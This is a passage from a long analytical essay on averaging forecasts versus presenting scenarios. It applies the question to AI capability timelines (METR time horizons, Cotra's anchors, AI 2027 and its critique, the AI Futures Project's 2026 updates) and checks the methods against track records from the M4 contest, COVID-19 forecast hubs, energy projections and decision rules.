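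The definition of success affects the forecast more than any plausible change in the weights. If success means completing a randomly chosen one-month task 80% of the time, the reanalysis gives dates of October 2030 for the exponential, June 2029 for the power law and January 2029 for the quadratic. With equal weights on all four curves, using this definition lowers the probability of success by the end of 2028 from 71% to about 18%.

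### What readers learn from the list and from the average

The four curves give an average of 71% for the end of 2028, but three give 84% or more and one gives zero. The disagreement is about whether growth will level off before AI systems reach one-month tasks. Evidence about a ceiling, such as a shortage of chips or money, could move the forecast towards either 94% or zero, while a more precise doubling time would move it much less. Four models that each gave 71% would produce the same average, but the uncertainty would be about timing and would call for different research.

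For the end of 2027, the disagreement is instead about whether growth is faster than exponential. The exponential and saturating curves give almost the same answer for that date, although one predicts unlimited growth and the other a plateau. A reader who sees only 27% and 71% would not know that the two numbers depend on different questions.

A list of dates also omits the chance of an early event. None of the curves has a mean date before November 2027, so a reader who sees only the four means might assume that nothing will happen by the middle of that year. The average gives a 7% chance by the end of June 2027, which comes from the early tails of the quadratic and the power law. A planner who would act on a 5% risk needs that figure, which the four means don't provide. The average also gives her a single number to check against the outcome, whereas a list that includes "2027", "2028" and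 "never" is compatible with almost any result.

### Cotra's weights on biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast that averaged several models. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

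| Anchor for the computation needed | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| What a human brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| A network like the brain, trained on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with feedback after a medium time | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after a long time | 15% |
| A network with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| What all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution | 10% |

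She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right. Like Davidson's initial weights on his update rules, her weights came from judgement. They mattered because the anchors ranged from roughly 10²⁴ arithmetical operations for a human lifetime to roughly 10⁴¹ for evolution. The low anchors therefore supplied most of the probability for early dates, and the high ones most of it for late dates.

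Cotra combined this distribution with a forecast of how much computation developers could afford and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the result was a median of 2050. All the anchors relied on the same forecast of affordable computation and algorithmic progress, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction, and reweighting them could not reveal it.

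Such an error can be large. Davidson later built a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, that set the computation needed for AGI in the same way. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms advanced faster than he had expected, and that updating the simulation for this, without changing the anchors, moves its median roughly ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

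### The two curves behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model, meant to show that the date was plausible, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

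The simpler of AI 2027's two methods extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes. One version was exponential, with a typical doubling time of 4.5 months. In the superexponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist writing as titotal (2025), reports a weight of roughly 40% on each version. The project's reply gives the superexponential version 45%.

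These weights came from arguments about how AI systems learn and from the faster growth since 2024, rather than from comparing how well the curves fit the data. They had a large effect on the forecast. With the other parameters at their medians, the superexponential curve put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the exponential curve put it in September 2028. If those had been the only two possible dates, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would have equaled the weight on the superexponential curve. The simulations also varied the other parameters, which weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

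titotal objects to the superexponential curve itself. Its horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting value. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that barely reacts to a 60-billion-fold change in the current ability of AI systems owes very little to measurements of that ability. The 10% figure had no stated justification, and the original simulations held it fixed while they varied most of the other inputs.

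The superexponential curve also made a disagreement about the threshold for a superhuman coder look smaller than it was. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The gap is a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, those doublings take 28 months. Under the superexponential curve they take less than eight, because the doublings have become so short by then. Giving that curve a high weight therefore makes the choice of threshold matter less.

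The exponential curve moderated the average less than its name suggests. In the model, AI systems increasingly sped up AI research, and this acceleration applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. The average gave no weight to steady exponential growth of the kind METR had extrapolated.

The project preferred its second method, which estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks and then added the time needed to close several remaining gaps. But titotal points out that this method reused the time-horizon calculation for one of its stages. Agreement between the two methods was therefore weaker evidence than if they had shared no parts.

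### The critique and the reply

To show how little the data constrain such a model, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results. They fit the results almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six other curves, each with a rationale for which data points to trust, give dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

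titotal endorses none of the six and offers no weights. The critique instead recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, much as advocates of robust decision making do. The project's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, agrees that many lines fit the data and that robust plans are wise. But it argues that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the timing. A student deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a high cost now for a career that may last decades. If she ignores AGI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming that it is far away.

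The data justify neither a 45% weight on a curve that goes to infinity in under four years nor a weight of zero. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger tried the code with that weight set to about zero, which was also a judgement about the shape of the curve.

The project's forecasters now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Their main argument is that AI systems better than humans at everything would have no finite time horizon. They also argue that very long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can do a 1,000-year task is close to doing a 2,000-year one. titotal doubts that this holds for the step from weeks to a year, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

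These arguments concern the curve's eventual behaviour more than its shape over the next few years. The horizon could grow exponentially for many more years and still become infinite in the distant future. The project's arguments therefore support including a superexponential curve more than they support the particular curve it chose.

The critique also led to corrections. Fixing the mistakes found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with some smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of reaching it by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month delay is longer than the 20-month gap between the exponential and superexponential dates. Averaging the two curves could not correct these mistakes, because the curves shared much of their code and many of their assumptions.

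### One model with adjustable parameters

In December 2025 the project replaced the timelines model with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation of AI research. It tracks computing power, researchers, the share of coding that AI systems do, and their skill at choosing experiments. The simulation draws its parameters, including the one for how much doublings speed up, from a distribution, so the forecaster no longer divides the weight between two separate curves.

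This is close to the larger model that Gelman and his co-authors prefer to averaging, but judgement still determines much of the answer. The AI Futures Project says only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are guesses. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replaced his superexponential setting with a pure exponential and left everything else alone, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, as in recent data, even the exponential gave 2030. Visitors to the project's website can make such changes themselves and see how much a disputed assumption matters, which a published average alone would not show.

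The simulation can vary only the things that its builders put in it. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. The project traces two of those years to a smaller boost to research from AI systems that cannot yet automate all coding. It attributes about a year each to:

- revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow;
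- slower growth in computing power and staff;
- the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. The spread of the old simulations gave little indication that such a large change was possible, because every run used the same incomplete account of research.

For this reason the forecasters adjust the simulation's results before publishing them. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. He had similarly moved the earlier model's median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date had turned out to look more accurate.

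Kokotajlo kept the simulation's median but widened the distribution on both sides. Such corrections serve the same purpose as a catch-all, except that the forecaster chooses how to spread the extra probability over dates. They follow no formula, so another forecaster could accept every parameter and still reach a different answer.

The project publishes Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts separately. Kokotajlo's date is late 2029 and Lifland's is early 2032, so an average would fall around the end of 2030, which is neither man's best estimate. The separate dates show that the two disagree, but not why, and a reader of a later update had to ask what the key disagreements were.

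### The updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project added METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and adopted METR's revised task suite. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

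Kokotajlo also made a change that was mostly a matter of opinion. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at his new doubling time, or less if the doublings speed up. Lowering the threshold may therefore account for up to a third of his shift of roughly 18 months.

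By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons, because it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. They added two other ways of estimating how far AI systems still had to go and combined all three in a mixture. Each forecaster chose his own weights.

- **Time horizon:** extend METR's trend to the length of task that an Automated Coder would need to complete.
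- **Coding uplift:** extend the trend in how much AI systems speed up programmers at the leading companies.
- **Revenue:** extend the leading AI company's revenue to the level that the forecaster would expect when coding becomes fully automatic.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what value would correspond to an Automated Coder, and because its trend looks closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure and are a more direct sign of coding ability than revenue is. These are sensible reasons for an order of preference, but they do not determine exact weights.

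The AI Futures Project also describes a simplified version of the uplift method that shows how much depends on the inputs. If programmers work U times as fast with AI systems as without them, the method assumes that U − 1 doubles at a constant rate. The time until U reaches the level of an Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂ [ (U at the Automated Coder − 1) / (U now − 1) ]

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. His other evidence gives different answers:

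| Current uplift | Doubling time | Time until an uplift of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | 44 months |

The survey probably overstates the uplift, because employees tend to overestimate how much AI systems help them. The low figure comes from a METR study, and METR thinks it is too low because programmers who expected AI systems to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's median of 21 months, or about May 2028, lies between them, but he had to decide how much to trust each source.

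The revenue method depends on similar judgements. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

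All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. Averaging similar dates gives about the same result whatever the weights, so the weights hardly affected the central date in August. They would matter again if, for example, revenue stalled while coding uplift kept rising.

The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. All three methods use the same simulation of computing power and research, and each forecaster chose the uncertain inputs for all of them. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. A flaw in the shared simulation, or a shared reluctance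 to depart from earlier dates, would make the methods agree even if all three were wrong.

The forecasters again made their own corrections. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because real progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. If his simulation still gave about mid-2028, a one-month shift puts a weight of roughly one twelfth on that comparison. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, thought the simulation was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

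All these probabilities assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about this, and its forecasters had not all made the same assumptions. The August forecast is therefore an average over methods within a single scenario. A reader who wants an unconditional probability has to estimate the chance of a slowdown herself. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay the Automated Coder beyond January 2030 whatever the technology allows, Halstead's 60% becomes 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

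## How averages and scenarios have fared in resolved forecasts

Most of the dates in forecasts of AI capability are still in the future, so those forecasts can't show which method works better. Other fields have longer records. Statisticians have run forecasting contests, epidemiologists published short-term forecasts and longer-term scenarios during the COVID-19 pandemic, and energy analysts can compare old projections with what happened.

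Averages are easier to check than scenarios because an average gives a number or a probability to compare with the outcome. A scenario describes only what would follow from certain assumptions, so a bad miss may be due to the assumptions, the model, or both.

### A contest with 100,000 series

Entrants in the M4 competition had to forecast the withheld latest values of 100,000 series of economic, financial, demographic and other data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, report that the forecasts ran six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly ones and 18 months for monthly ones, which together made up 95% of all the series.

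According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, which was also a combination. An average of eight methods, weighted by a machine-learning algorithm, came second. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark.

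The count of 12 out of 17 would be more informative if it were compared with the share of combinations among all entries. The runner-up is more useful evidence because it shows that estimated weights can do very well when they are learned from thousands of series. A forecaster with one short series of AI time horizons can't learn weights this way.

Based on the contest, Castle and colleagues recommend averaging over all methods that are not "poisonous", including some that adapt quickly after a sudden change. They also recommend damping trends. The Theta method, which won the previous contest in the series, extends roughly half of the past trend. Halving the trend in the logarithm of a time horizon that doubles every four months would give a doubling time of eight months, so the horizon would grow 2.8-fold over the next year instead of 8-fold. But the advice comes from results averaged over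 many unrelated series, which the organisers had anonymised, so entrants could not investigate what was causing a trend or whether it was likely to last.

### Averages of epidemic forecasts

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble with 27 other models over 79 weeks, using forecasts of weekly deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead.

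They used the weighted interval score, for which lower is better. The score for a single 95% interval is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end. An interval of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if it contains the outcome and 500 if the outcome is 210. The weighted score combines several such intervals. In the table, a score of 1 means a forecast did as well as a baseline that expects deaths to stay at their latest level.

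| Forecast | Relative error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Median of the other 27 models | 0.92 | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble's error was a third lower than the median model's and only 3% lower than the best single model's, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model would be best. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. Combining models doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since the worst model in the table was a smaller ensemble from one team.

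The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and so did the ensemble. Forecasts also became less accurate further ahead, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one week. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week, mainly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise.

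Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts because cases change direction earlier. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles again outperformed other approaches, but in the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. In the last published set, the outcome fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

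The Hub's record is strong evidence that averaging protects against choosing a bad model, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a change in growth, which is what forecasters of AI capability disagree about.

### Why pooling can help after a sudden change

*Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) tries to explain why averages so often beat the individual forecasts in them. If one model is right and the process generating the data never changes, averaging that model's forecasts with others only makes them worse. Hendry and Clements therefore studied models that each leave something out, in settings with structural breaks, which are sudden shifts in that process.

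In one simulation, an outcome depends equally on two inputs, and each of two models includes only one of them. After 20 observations the first input jumps. The model without that input doesn't account for the jump, so its forecast is too low. If the two inputs normally rise together, the other model's estimate of the first input's effect includes part of the second's, so its forecast is too high, and averaging the two forecasts nearly cancels the errors. If the inputs normally move in opposite directions, the other model's forecast barely rises, and both forecasts are too low.

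| Situation | Model with the first input | Model with the second input | Equal average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No jump | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Jump, with opposite errors | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| Jump, with errors in the same direction | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 |

The figures are mean squared errors over 50,000 simulated data sets. When the two models err in opposite directions, the average has less than a fifth of the better model's error. When they err in the same direction, its error falls between theirs.

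Breaks also explain part of the success of equal weights. A model that has not yet had a break has a good record and so gets a large estimated weight, which makes the combined forecast worse when that model does break. In the simulation with opposite errors, weights estimated from the earlier data gave errors of 0.34 and 0.40, depending on the method, compared with 0.31 for equal weights.

Pooling can't help much when the outcome itself breaks suddenly from its past pattern after the forecasts are published. Hendry and Clements write that all methods will then fail, usually in the same direction. Pooling helps later, because some methods recover quickly while others keep missing for many periods, so the average does well over repeated breaks. If a new training method suddenly doubled the pace of AI progress, every curve fitted to the old data would predict too little progress, and so would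 any average of them.

### A straight line and an exponential

Hendry and Clements also revisited an early example from Bates and Granger that is similar to the problem of choosing a growth curve. The data are the yearly output of British gas, electricity and water from 1948 to 1965. One model is a straight line and the other an exponential, each refitted every year to forecast the next.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors, 1950–65 |
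| --- | --- |
| Straight line | 263.3 |
| Exponential | 84.4 |
| 16% line, 84% exponential | 78.8 |
| Exponential, corrected for its average past error | 77.0 |
| Exponential growth, restarted from the latest value | 59.0 |

The combination narrowly beat the exponential, but only with a weight chosen in hindsight. Equal weights would have given about 110, clearly worse than the exponential alone. Combining helped because, in later years, the line was usually too low and the exponential usually too high. Correcting the exponential for its past errors removed the combination's advantage, and forecasting growth from the latest observation instead of the fitted curve did better still.

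The last correction is easy to apply to AI time horizons. If the newest systems are all well above the fitted curve, the forecaster can start the extrapolation from them. But one system's measured horizon may be wrong by a factor of two, and extrapolating from it carries that error into the forecast for every later date. A reasonable compromise would be to shift the curve by the average gap between it and the last few systems.

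### Shared errors and near-copies

The limits of averaging are easy to calculate. If K unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their equal average is

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

The average of ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors has a tenth of the error variance of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has 82% of that variance, and adding more forecasts cannot bring it below 80%. A member forecast with an error variance below that limit may well beat the average.

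Near-identical models make an average worse by taking weight away from better ones. Suppose nine forecasts are near-copies of each other, with an error variance of 2, and a tenth is independent, with a variance of 1. The equal average of all ten has a variance of 0.81 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.63, which is much worse than the tenth forecast alone. If the forecaster first merges the nine copies and then averages the two groups equally, the variance falls to 0.75.

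Merging similar models in this way would also stop near-copies from dominating an average of growth curves for AI capability, but it would not remove the errors that all the curves share.

### Scenarios tested against a pandemic

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, made projections three to twelve months ahead. It averaged models within each scenario but gave no probabilities to the scenarios. Each round after the first had four scenarios, which combined two settings of one uncertainty with two of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario.

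Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked the 14 published rounds. To separate the errors of the scenarios from those of the models, they worked as follows:

1. They dropped all weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant.
2. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario or scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened.
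3. They scored the models on those scenarios and weeks only.

The assumptions held up fairly well at first. For 14 of the 19 uncertainties that the researchers could check, the true value was between the two settings for all or most of the period. But unforeseen variants overturned key assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, an average of 22 weeks after the projections began. The Hub abandoned another round before publication because Omicron appeared.

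Where the assumptions were close to reality, the ensemble did well. It was the best forecast in 19 of 42 comparisons and among the best three in 39. Its error for cases was 46% lower than that of a forecast of no change, but 48% higher than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which used much more recent data. Across all rounds, about 79% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals, compared with about 40% for the typical single model.

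Accurate assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. When the Delta variant spread in 2021, the scenarios had the right range for its transmissibility, but the ensemble missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people's behaviour changed. If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios closest to what happened should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with less accurate assumptions gave a better projection.

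The Hub did best in the first Omicron wave, when South African data had already shown roughly how the variant behaved and people's behaviour stayed fairly stable. The Hub's scenarios were also useful in ways that a score does not measure. For example, comparing scenarios with and without a new booster helped officials decide to recommend it to a wide range of ages.

These results support averaging models within a scenario. They provide little evidence on whether to average across scenarios, because the researchers chose the closest scenario after the event. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison in the scenarios' favour. An official reading four projections in advance would not have known which one to use.

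### How the Hub combined its models

The Scenario Modeling Hub compared the linear pool, or mixture, with the Vincent average, which takes the mean or median of the models' values at each quantile. In the earlier example of two models centred on 2028 and 2036, the linear pool keeps both peaks. The Vincent average has a single peak at 2032 with a standard deviation of one year, so the models' disagreement disappears from the forecast.

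The Hub's organisers chose the linear pool because they thought the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic, and the linear pool gave better results. A trimmed version, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, did best.

Trimming could be a mistake when there are only a few growth curves. The four METR curves gave probabilities of roughly 84%, 99%, 100% and 0% that AI systems will manage one-month tasks by the end of 2028. Their average is 71%. Dropping the highest and lowest raises it to about 92%, because that removes the only curve that levels off. An outlier among nine similar models is probably a bad model, but with four curves it may be the only one that represents a serious possibility.

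### Misreading the gap between two scenarios

People often estimate what a policy would achieve by comparing a scenario that includes it with one that doesn't. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, asked when the difference between the two is a reliable guide.

In a model that is linear in a single policy variable, a scenario that raises the variable by δ changes the first-period prediction by δ times the estimated coefficient. The standard error of that difference is δ times the coefficient's standard error. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Raising the variable by 1 gives a difference of 0.5 ± 0.2, and raising it by 10 gives 5 ± 2. Both differences are 2.5 standard errors from zero. A wide gap between two paths on a chart therefore adds no evidence that the variable matters beyond the original coefficient estimate.

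The comparison also assumes invariance, meaning that the model's relationships stay the same when policy changes. Hendry and Pretis simulated a case in which they do not. An agency raises a variable by two units, and a model that accurately describes the past implies that the outcome will rise by 1.0 at once and eventually by about 1.4. But people change their behaviour in ways that offset the policy, so the outcome hardly moves. The model's fit to past data would not have revealed this, although the analyst can test whether its relationships survived earlier policy changes.

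A published scenario can change policy. In 2020, a projection that half a million people in Britain might die under the existing approach to COVID-19 led the government to restrict social contact, and far fewer died in the first wave. The projection had assumed that the existing approach would continue, so the lower death toll did not show that it was wrong.

The same problem arises when an analyst compares AI progress with and without a voluntary slowdown by the leading laboratories. The estimated difference will be too large if the analyst ignores that other companies would respond by hiring the researchers and buying the chips. It can also be too small, for example if the analyst lowers investment but holds the supply of chips fixed, because lower investment would eventually reduce that supply too.

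### When every projection misses

Draper's 1995 paper includes a case in which projections from many models and scenarios all missed the actual outcome. Around 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University projected the price of oil with ten models and twelve scenarios, which varied assumptions such as supply, demand and economic growth. The projections for 1986 ranged from about $27 to more than $50 a barrel, but the actual price was about $13.

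Any weighted average of those projections is at least $27, more than twice the actual price of $13. Showing them separately would have been no better, because even a reader who prepared for the whole range would have been unprepared for $13. Draper proposes treating the spread between models and between scenarios as part of the uncertainty, which widens the forecast. A catch-all would also have helped a little. If the forecaster had given it 10% of the probability, spread evenly from zero to $100, prices below $27 would have had at least a 2.7% chance instead of almost none.

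The International Energy Agency's (IEA) scenarios for solar power missed in the other direction, by being too low. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency's main scenario had it reaching 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, and actual growth was about 40%. The scenario assumed no new government policies, so it was not a forecast of what governments would do. But many readers used it as a forecast, and the agency's later scenarios kept underestimating solar power.

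In forecasts of solar power's cost, an error in one assumption can spread to others. Under Wright's law, a common rule in technology forecasting, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, cost falls by about 3.5% a year when total production grows 12% a year, and by about 10% when it grows 40%. Lower costs also increase sales, so an analyst who underestimates either sales or the fall in costs will underestimate the other.

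*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. That took it to about 20% of its 2010 level by 2020, compared with 77% under the average projection and at least 54% under the most optimistic. No weighting of these projections could have produced an accurate average, and having thousands of them did not help, because they shared the same bias. Way and colleagues instead forecast costs with simple probabilistic versions of trends such as Wright's law, which they had tested on the past costs of more than 50 technologies.

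*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested such trend models against expert judgement for six energy technologies. The team made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates and checked them against costs in 2019. The trend models did better overall than the experts, but all the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and her colleagues attribute the underestimates to changes across the whole energy sector, such as new policies.

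Following the advice from M4 to damp trends would have made most of these cost forecasts worse. Whether to damp trends when forecasting AI depends on whether AI capability is more like a typical economic series or a technology with falling costs and growing investment. The second comparison seems closer, but people chose to study solar power partly because its growth was so surprising. Technologies that stalled get less attention, so the energy cases probably overstate how often the fast trend turns out to be right.

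### From these cases to AI capability

Forecasters of AI capability have far fewer chances to test a method. The Forecast Hub's evaluation covered up to 17,006 outcomes per model, and although outcomes in neighbouring weeks and states are not independent, a bad model was unlikely to go unnoticed. METR's series has a couple of dozen AI systems. Some M4 forecasts extend six years ahead, about as far as the longer AI forecasts, but their results could be averaged over 23,000 yearly series.

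One early test of AI forecasts came in February 2026, when METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded both its old trend of doubling every seven months and the ceiling of the simple S-curve. Any weighted average of those two curves would have been too low. An exponential with the more recent doubling time of 4.3 months came closer, at about 8 hours. Adding a forecast that relied on different data would have helped more than adjusting the weights on the first two. However, this is only one result, and it is very uncertain.

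The measure is also less stable than those in the other cases. A barrel of oil or a weekly count of deaths means roughly the same thing at any level, apart from errors in reporting. But METR has had to change its tasks as AI systems became too capable for them, and one such change raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, that increase equals nearly two months of progress.

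Wide measurement intervals are a bigger problem. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the same rate. The average dates that the exponential and quadratic curves give for one-month tasks are only ten months apart. Unless the measurements improve, AI systems could pass that threshold without anyone being able to tell which curve forecast it better.

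## What decision-makers need, and what they do with scenarios

A planner may have to decide whether to prepare for fast AI progress long before anyone can tell which growth curve is right, but sometimes she doesn't need to know. Suppose that she loses 10, in any unit, by preparing, and that fast growth makes her lose 100 if she has not prepared and nothing more if she has. If fast growth means that AI systems succeed half the time on one-month tasks by the end of 2027, the equal-weight average gave it a probability of 27% with all four growth curves and 36% without the saturating one.

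A common rule is to minimise expected cost, the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of fast growth, preparing costs 10 and not preparing costs 100p on average, so the planner should prepare whenever p is above 10%. Both weightings give a p well above 10%, so she can decide to prepare without settling the argument about the saturating curve.

If preparing costs 30, the threshold rises to 30% and the two weightings lead to different decisions, but acting on the wrong one has a limited effect on the expected cost. A planner who does not prepare when the probability is really 36% has an expected cost of 36 instead of 30, and one who prepares when it is really 27% pays 30 instead of 27. Whatever preparing costs, using one of these weightings when the other is correct raises the expected cost by at most 100 × (0.36 − 0.27), or 9. The increase could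 be much larger if both weightings are wrong.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, needs no probabilities. It picks the choice whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice in the same future.

| | Regret if growth is fast | Regret if growth is slow | Largest regret |
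| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare, at a cost of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not prepare | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare, at a cost of 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Do not prepare | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Under minimax regret, the planner prepares in both cases, and would do so at any cost below 50. She would have the same cut-off if she minimised expected cost and thought fast growth had a probability of 50%. With two choices and two futures, minimax regret always agrees with minimising expected cost at equal probabilities. A planner who believes the probability is 27% but follows minimax regret is therefore acting as if it were nearly twice as high, which may be prudent but is not neutral.

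Minimax regret is also odd in that adding an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose preparing costs 30, and the planner could also expand her business, which would gain 50 if growth is slow and lose 300 if it is fast.

| | Cost if growth is fast | Cost if growth is slow | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Expand | 300 | −50 | 270 |

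Expanding is the worst of the three options by minimax regret, and by expected cost at either 27% or 36%. But because it would have done so well under slow growth, including it raises the regret of preparing from 30 to 80, which makes not preparing the best choice by minimax regret. Under the expected-cost rule, adding a third option never changes the order of the other two.

Each rule depends on assumptions the planner must accept. Minimising expected cost requires a probability for each future, and it treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. That is wrong if losing 100 would bankrupt the organisation, unless the costs already include the damage from bankruptcy. Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but any future on the list can determine the choice, however unlikely it is, so the planner must decide which futures are too far-fetched to list.

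Both calculations also assumed that preparation prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, the expected-cost threshold is 20% when preparing costs 10 and 60% when it costs 30. Both weightings and minimax regret then favour preparing at a cost of 10 but not at 30. In this example, a better estimate of how well preparation works would be more useful than settling the weights or the decision rule.

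### Schneider against the emissions scenarios

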